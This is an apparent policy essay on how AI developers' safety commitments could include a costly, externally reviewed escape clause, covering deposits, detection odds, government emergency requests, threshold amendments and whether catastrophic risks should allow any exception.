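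The review should allow for honest mistakes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe-harbor rules that can reduce the penalty for a company that finds its own violation through an audit, discloses it promptly and corrects it, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. The clause could likewise return most of the deposit to a developer that reports an error in its claim. The offer should end when the review begins, so that a developer that lied can't wait to confess until the reviewers seem likely to find out.

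### Which costs deter false claims

Any burden on invoking an escape clause discourages its use, even when that use is justified. The useful burdens are those that fall more heavily on false claims than on true ones.

| Cost | Burden on a true claim | Extra burden on a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing reasons | Embarrassment and some lost secrets | Critics may expose it, if they can check |
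| Outside review | Staff time and a short wait | The reviewers may refuse |
| Extra protections elsewhere | Their full price | None |
| Delay before release | Lost time, which matters most in a real emergency | None |
| Loss of certification | More exposure to lawsuits | None, unless only false claims lead to it |
| Forfeitable deposit | Interest, and the risk of a wrong finding | Loss of the deposit if reviewers catch the lie |

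Delay before release is the worst of these. If a false claimant expects to earn $100 million evenly over 90 days, a two-week wait costs it about $16 million. If the model is meant to stop an attack already under way, the same wait could destroy most of the model's value. A waiting period after the escape is better, because the developer can still act when it needs to. The illustration includes 17 days of review and notice only because the evaluators need time to test, and even that delay is too long for some emergencies.

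Extra protections elsewhere, such as more staff watching for misuse, can offset part of the harm. But they cost an honest developer as much as a dishonest one, and either may offer protections it had already planned.

Certification matters only if developers value it. Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorized and overseen by government, certify developers that volunteer, and that certified developers be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. A developer that lost its certificate by using the escape clause could again be sued over such misuse, which would worry it most if it expected its model to do harm. Certification is therefore better at discouraging dangerous releases than false claims. If developers lost their certificates only for making false claims, a certificate would work like a deposit, though nobody would know its exact value.

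Publication is a weak penalty if hardly anyone reacts, as Karnofsky expects. The illustration still requires publication because it gives employees and rivals something specific to challenge.

### Setting the deposit

Suppose a false claim would earn a developer $100 million, and reviewers catch a quarter of such claims. With a deposit of D million dollars, lying gains the developer 100 − 0.25 × D on average. That is negative only if the deposit exceeds $400 million. In general:

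deposit > gain from a false claim / chance of catching it

The table shows how better verification lowers the deposit, assuming 8% annual interest and a 5% chance that reviewers wrongly condemn an honest claim.

| Chance of catching a false claim | Deposit must exceed | If a caught developer also surrenders its gain | Interest per year | Average loss on an honest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $400 million | $300 million | $32 million | $20 million |
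| 50% | $200 million | $100 million | $16 million | $10 million |
| 80% | $125 million | $25 million | $10 million | $6 million |
| 95% | $105 million | $5 million | $8 million | $5 million |

The last two columns refer to the larger deposit. Raising the chance of detection from 25% to 80% would save an honest developer $22 million a year in interest and about $14 million on each claim, which gives it a selfish reason to offer evaluators better access. This works only if the evaluators become more accurate. If they caught more liars just by rejecting more claims, they would also wrongly reject more than 5% of honest claims, and if they were guessing at random, the deposit would be no more than a fee.

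Making a caught developer surrender its gain reduces the amount it has to set aside in advance, without changing the total penalty. At a 25% chance of detection, the developer loses $400 million either way, but if $100 million of that is its surrendered gain, it has to set aside only $300 million. The difficulty is working out how much the release earned.

Drafters also have to decide when to collect the deposit. If developers pay it with each claim, those that never invoke the clause pay nothing, but a developer could avoid paying by releasing its model without filing a claim. If developers pay it when they adopt the commitment, their money is tied up for years, but the evaluators can declare the deposit forfeit if a developer quietly breaches the commitment instead of filing a claim. Voluntary frameworks mostly lack a severe penalty for such breaches. A developer that abandons or loosens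 the commitment should also have to wait, perhaps 180 days, to get its deposit back.

The same deposit won't suit every company. A developer that takes in $500 million a year would need nearly ten months of revenue to cover a $400 million deposit. It would be fairer to base the deposit on what the release is likely to earn. But if the deposit is too high, the developer would rather withdraw from the commitment, as in Rosendorff and Milner's model.

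Forfeited money shouldn't go to rivals, who would then profit from accusations, or to the evaluators, who would profit from finding violations. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents already in use, proposes destroying it instead. An operator would post a bond and lose it if its agent did verified harm. The operator's liability would be capped at the bond if the agent stayed within its authorized limits, and unlimited if it didn't. The bond also gives some indication of how risky the operator believes its agent to be.

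That design gives operators a good reason to stay within the rules, but it fits catastrophic risks poorly. Once the possible damage far exceeds the bond, the limit on liability weakens the incentive to be careful. Most reckless releases will also not end in catastrophe, so a bond forfeited only when harm occurs would rarely punish them. The illustration penalizes the false claim itself, whether or not it leads to harm.

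### A rival with weaker protections

In the opening case, the developer's protections need another four months of work. Suppose they already stop 96% of dangerous requests, and a rival starts selling a comparable model with protections that testers usually defeat. The developer files its claim, and the evaluators test both models and approve it on day 10. The developer releases its model on day 17. The suspension ends on day 107, about two weeks before the protections are due, so the developer must speed up the work, win an extension or take the model off sale until the protections are ready.

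The easiest way for a developer to abuse the clause would be to create the trigger itself. It could license its model to a small company, let that company sell it without protections, and then cite the sale as a rival's lapse. The evaluators should therefore disregard any rival that the developer owns, funds or supplies. They should also ask whether people who would misuse the developer's model could get and afford the rival's instead.

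One developer's use of an escape clause could also lead others to use theirs. The deposit discourages this because it stays at risk however many rivals have lapsed. Where possible, a better response is for everyone to stop. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) includes a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett called "coordinated pausing". When a model fails tests for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses and the other participants pause related work. But rivals that never joined can ignore the pause, and they are the most likely to cause the problem.

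### An urgent request from a government

Suppose that hackers are attacking hospitals, and the government asks a developer to provide a powerful security model before testing is complete. The developer might not need to suspend its commitment if the commitment already makes an exception for vetted defenders. Anthropic's standard protections, for example, include access controls that exempt trusted users from some of its filters.

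If it doesn't, the illustration would need a second trigger and a faster procedure. A named official could request access in writing, stating the purpose, the users and an end date. The developer could then give those users access at once, and the evaluators would have 72 hours to approve or end it. The sum at stake should be smaller. If the work earned the developer $20 million, a penalty of just over $80 million would deter a false claim with a 25% chance of detection, and an honest developer's expected loss from a wrong finding would fall to about $4 million.

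Both the developer and the government could abuse this. The developer's sales team might draft the request and find an official to sign it, or the government might say it needs the model for defense and then use it to attack. A company may also find it hard to refuse a request from a government that can block its releases. The administration already regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

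The escape clause should require more than an official's signature. At least one evaluator needs the security clearance to see who is using the model and for what. The weights should stay on servers the developer controls, so it can end access when the emergency is over.

### A threshold that measures the wrong thing

Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently as a reason to require stricter protections. In October 2024, the company decided that this ability, at the levels it had considered, didn't warrant those protections, and made it a checkpoint that prompts more testing. The company has also revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since April 2026, which it says "has proven difficult to operationalize".

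A developer that finds a threshold is wrong should amend the commitment rather than use the escape clause. When the escape expired after 90 days, the threshold would still be wrong, and the developer would have to escape again or hold back a harmless model. The danger of allowing amendments is that any developer can call a threshold mistaken as soon as its model crosses it.

One protection is to keep the old threshold for models the developer has already tested and apply the new one only to later models. This would sometimes hold back a safe model, so the evaluators could make an exception if they agreed the old test was flawed. Evidence from before the model crossed the threshold, such as a dated internal memo criticizing the test, should count for more than arguments made afterwards.

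A developer may also try to avoid amending its commitment by arguing that the commitment doesn't apply. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released a coding model that missed the company's own honesty threshold, and xAI said the threshold didn't apply. Under the illustrative clause, a dispute over whether a threshold applies would go to the evaluators before the model's release.

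Amendments should also list each commitment they remove. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped a commitment on deleting model weights. *Silent Revision* classes this removal as only partly announced, because the accompanying post described the removal of hard unilateral commitments in general but didn't mention this one.

### Should catastrophic risks allow any escape?

Some people would object that a promise to prevent a catastrophe should have no escape clause, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose an early release adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people, which is ten deaths on average. If a regulator values each life at $10 million, the expected harm is $100 million, which cancels the developer's whole gain in the deposit example. No test can show that the added risk is lower than 1 in 100,000, so an honest evaluator would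 struggle to approve the claim.

Temptation is another reason to leave out an escape clause. Human rights treaties forbid torture even in an emergency, partly because that is when governments most want to use it. An absolute rule is also easier to defend to investors, and nobody has to spend money making the case for an exception.

The main reply to leaving out the clause is that a developer can still abandon the commitment in other ways. Anthropic ended its promise to pause by amendment, without an outside finding or an end date. And if a rival's model already gives attackers the same help, the risk added by another model may be close to zero.

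Finke's treaty proposal includes a right to withdraw largely because a country outside the treaty might be able to build frontier AI. If no such country existed, Finke would leave the right out. This suggests that the case for an escape clause is weakest where a rival's conduct doesn't affect the danger, as with loss of control. Publishing weights is also a bad candidate for an escape clause, because the developer can't undo it.

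The objection therefore seems right about loss of control and about publishing weights, and the illustration allows no escape for either. The objection is less convincing when a rival has already created the misuse risk and the developer can withdraw its model and keeps most of its protections running. Even then, the clause should require the evaluators to reject the claim if they can't tell whether the release adds to the danger.

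### Would developers accept the price?

A developer that can write its own promises has little reason to risk $400 million on one. The biggest labs have shown some signs of being willing to give things up, although endorsing a cost in general is much easier than depositing money. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs took nine hours one Saturday in September to endorse slowing development and putting safety ahead of growth "even at a cost".

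*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a game in which developers choose whether to promise safe conduct. Those that promise and then cheat may face a sanction that slows them down, while those that never promised face none. A strict escape clause could likewise burden careful companies while reckless ones never commit. In the game, a developer that punishes a cheating partner also slows itself down, which is a good reason to leave enforcement to an outside body.

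Developers are more likely to sign if they get something in return, such as the liability protection in Ball's plan. If that protection were worth $50 million a year to a developer, it would more than cover the $32 million in interest on a $400 million deposit. The public would pay for part of the protection, because some victims could no longer sue. A government could instead make the deposit a condition of selling to its agencies. Without an incentive or a legal requirement, companies will probably accept outside review and publication well before they accept a deposit of this size.

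### Proof and secrecy

Reviewers can check a developer's claim without publishing the evidence, so the objection that a developer can't prove its claim without revealing secrets is weaker than it looks. Under Anthropic's existing rules, outside reviewers may not disclose confidential information, such as a model's architecture or size, but are otherwise free to publish their conclusions, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

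The trigger in the illustration avoids much of the problem by relying on models that anyone can buy, but it doesn't help a developer that fears a rival's unreleased model. Even if the developer has good intelligence that the rival is using a dangerous system internally, its claim fails unless it can show the evidence at least to evaluators bound by confidentiality. Some honest claims will fail this way, but accepting them on trust would also mean accepting any false claim that a developer said it couldn't document.
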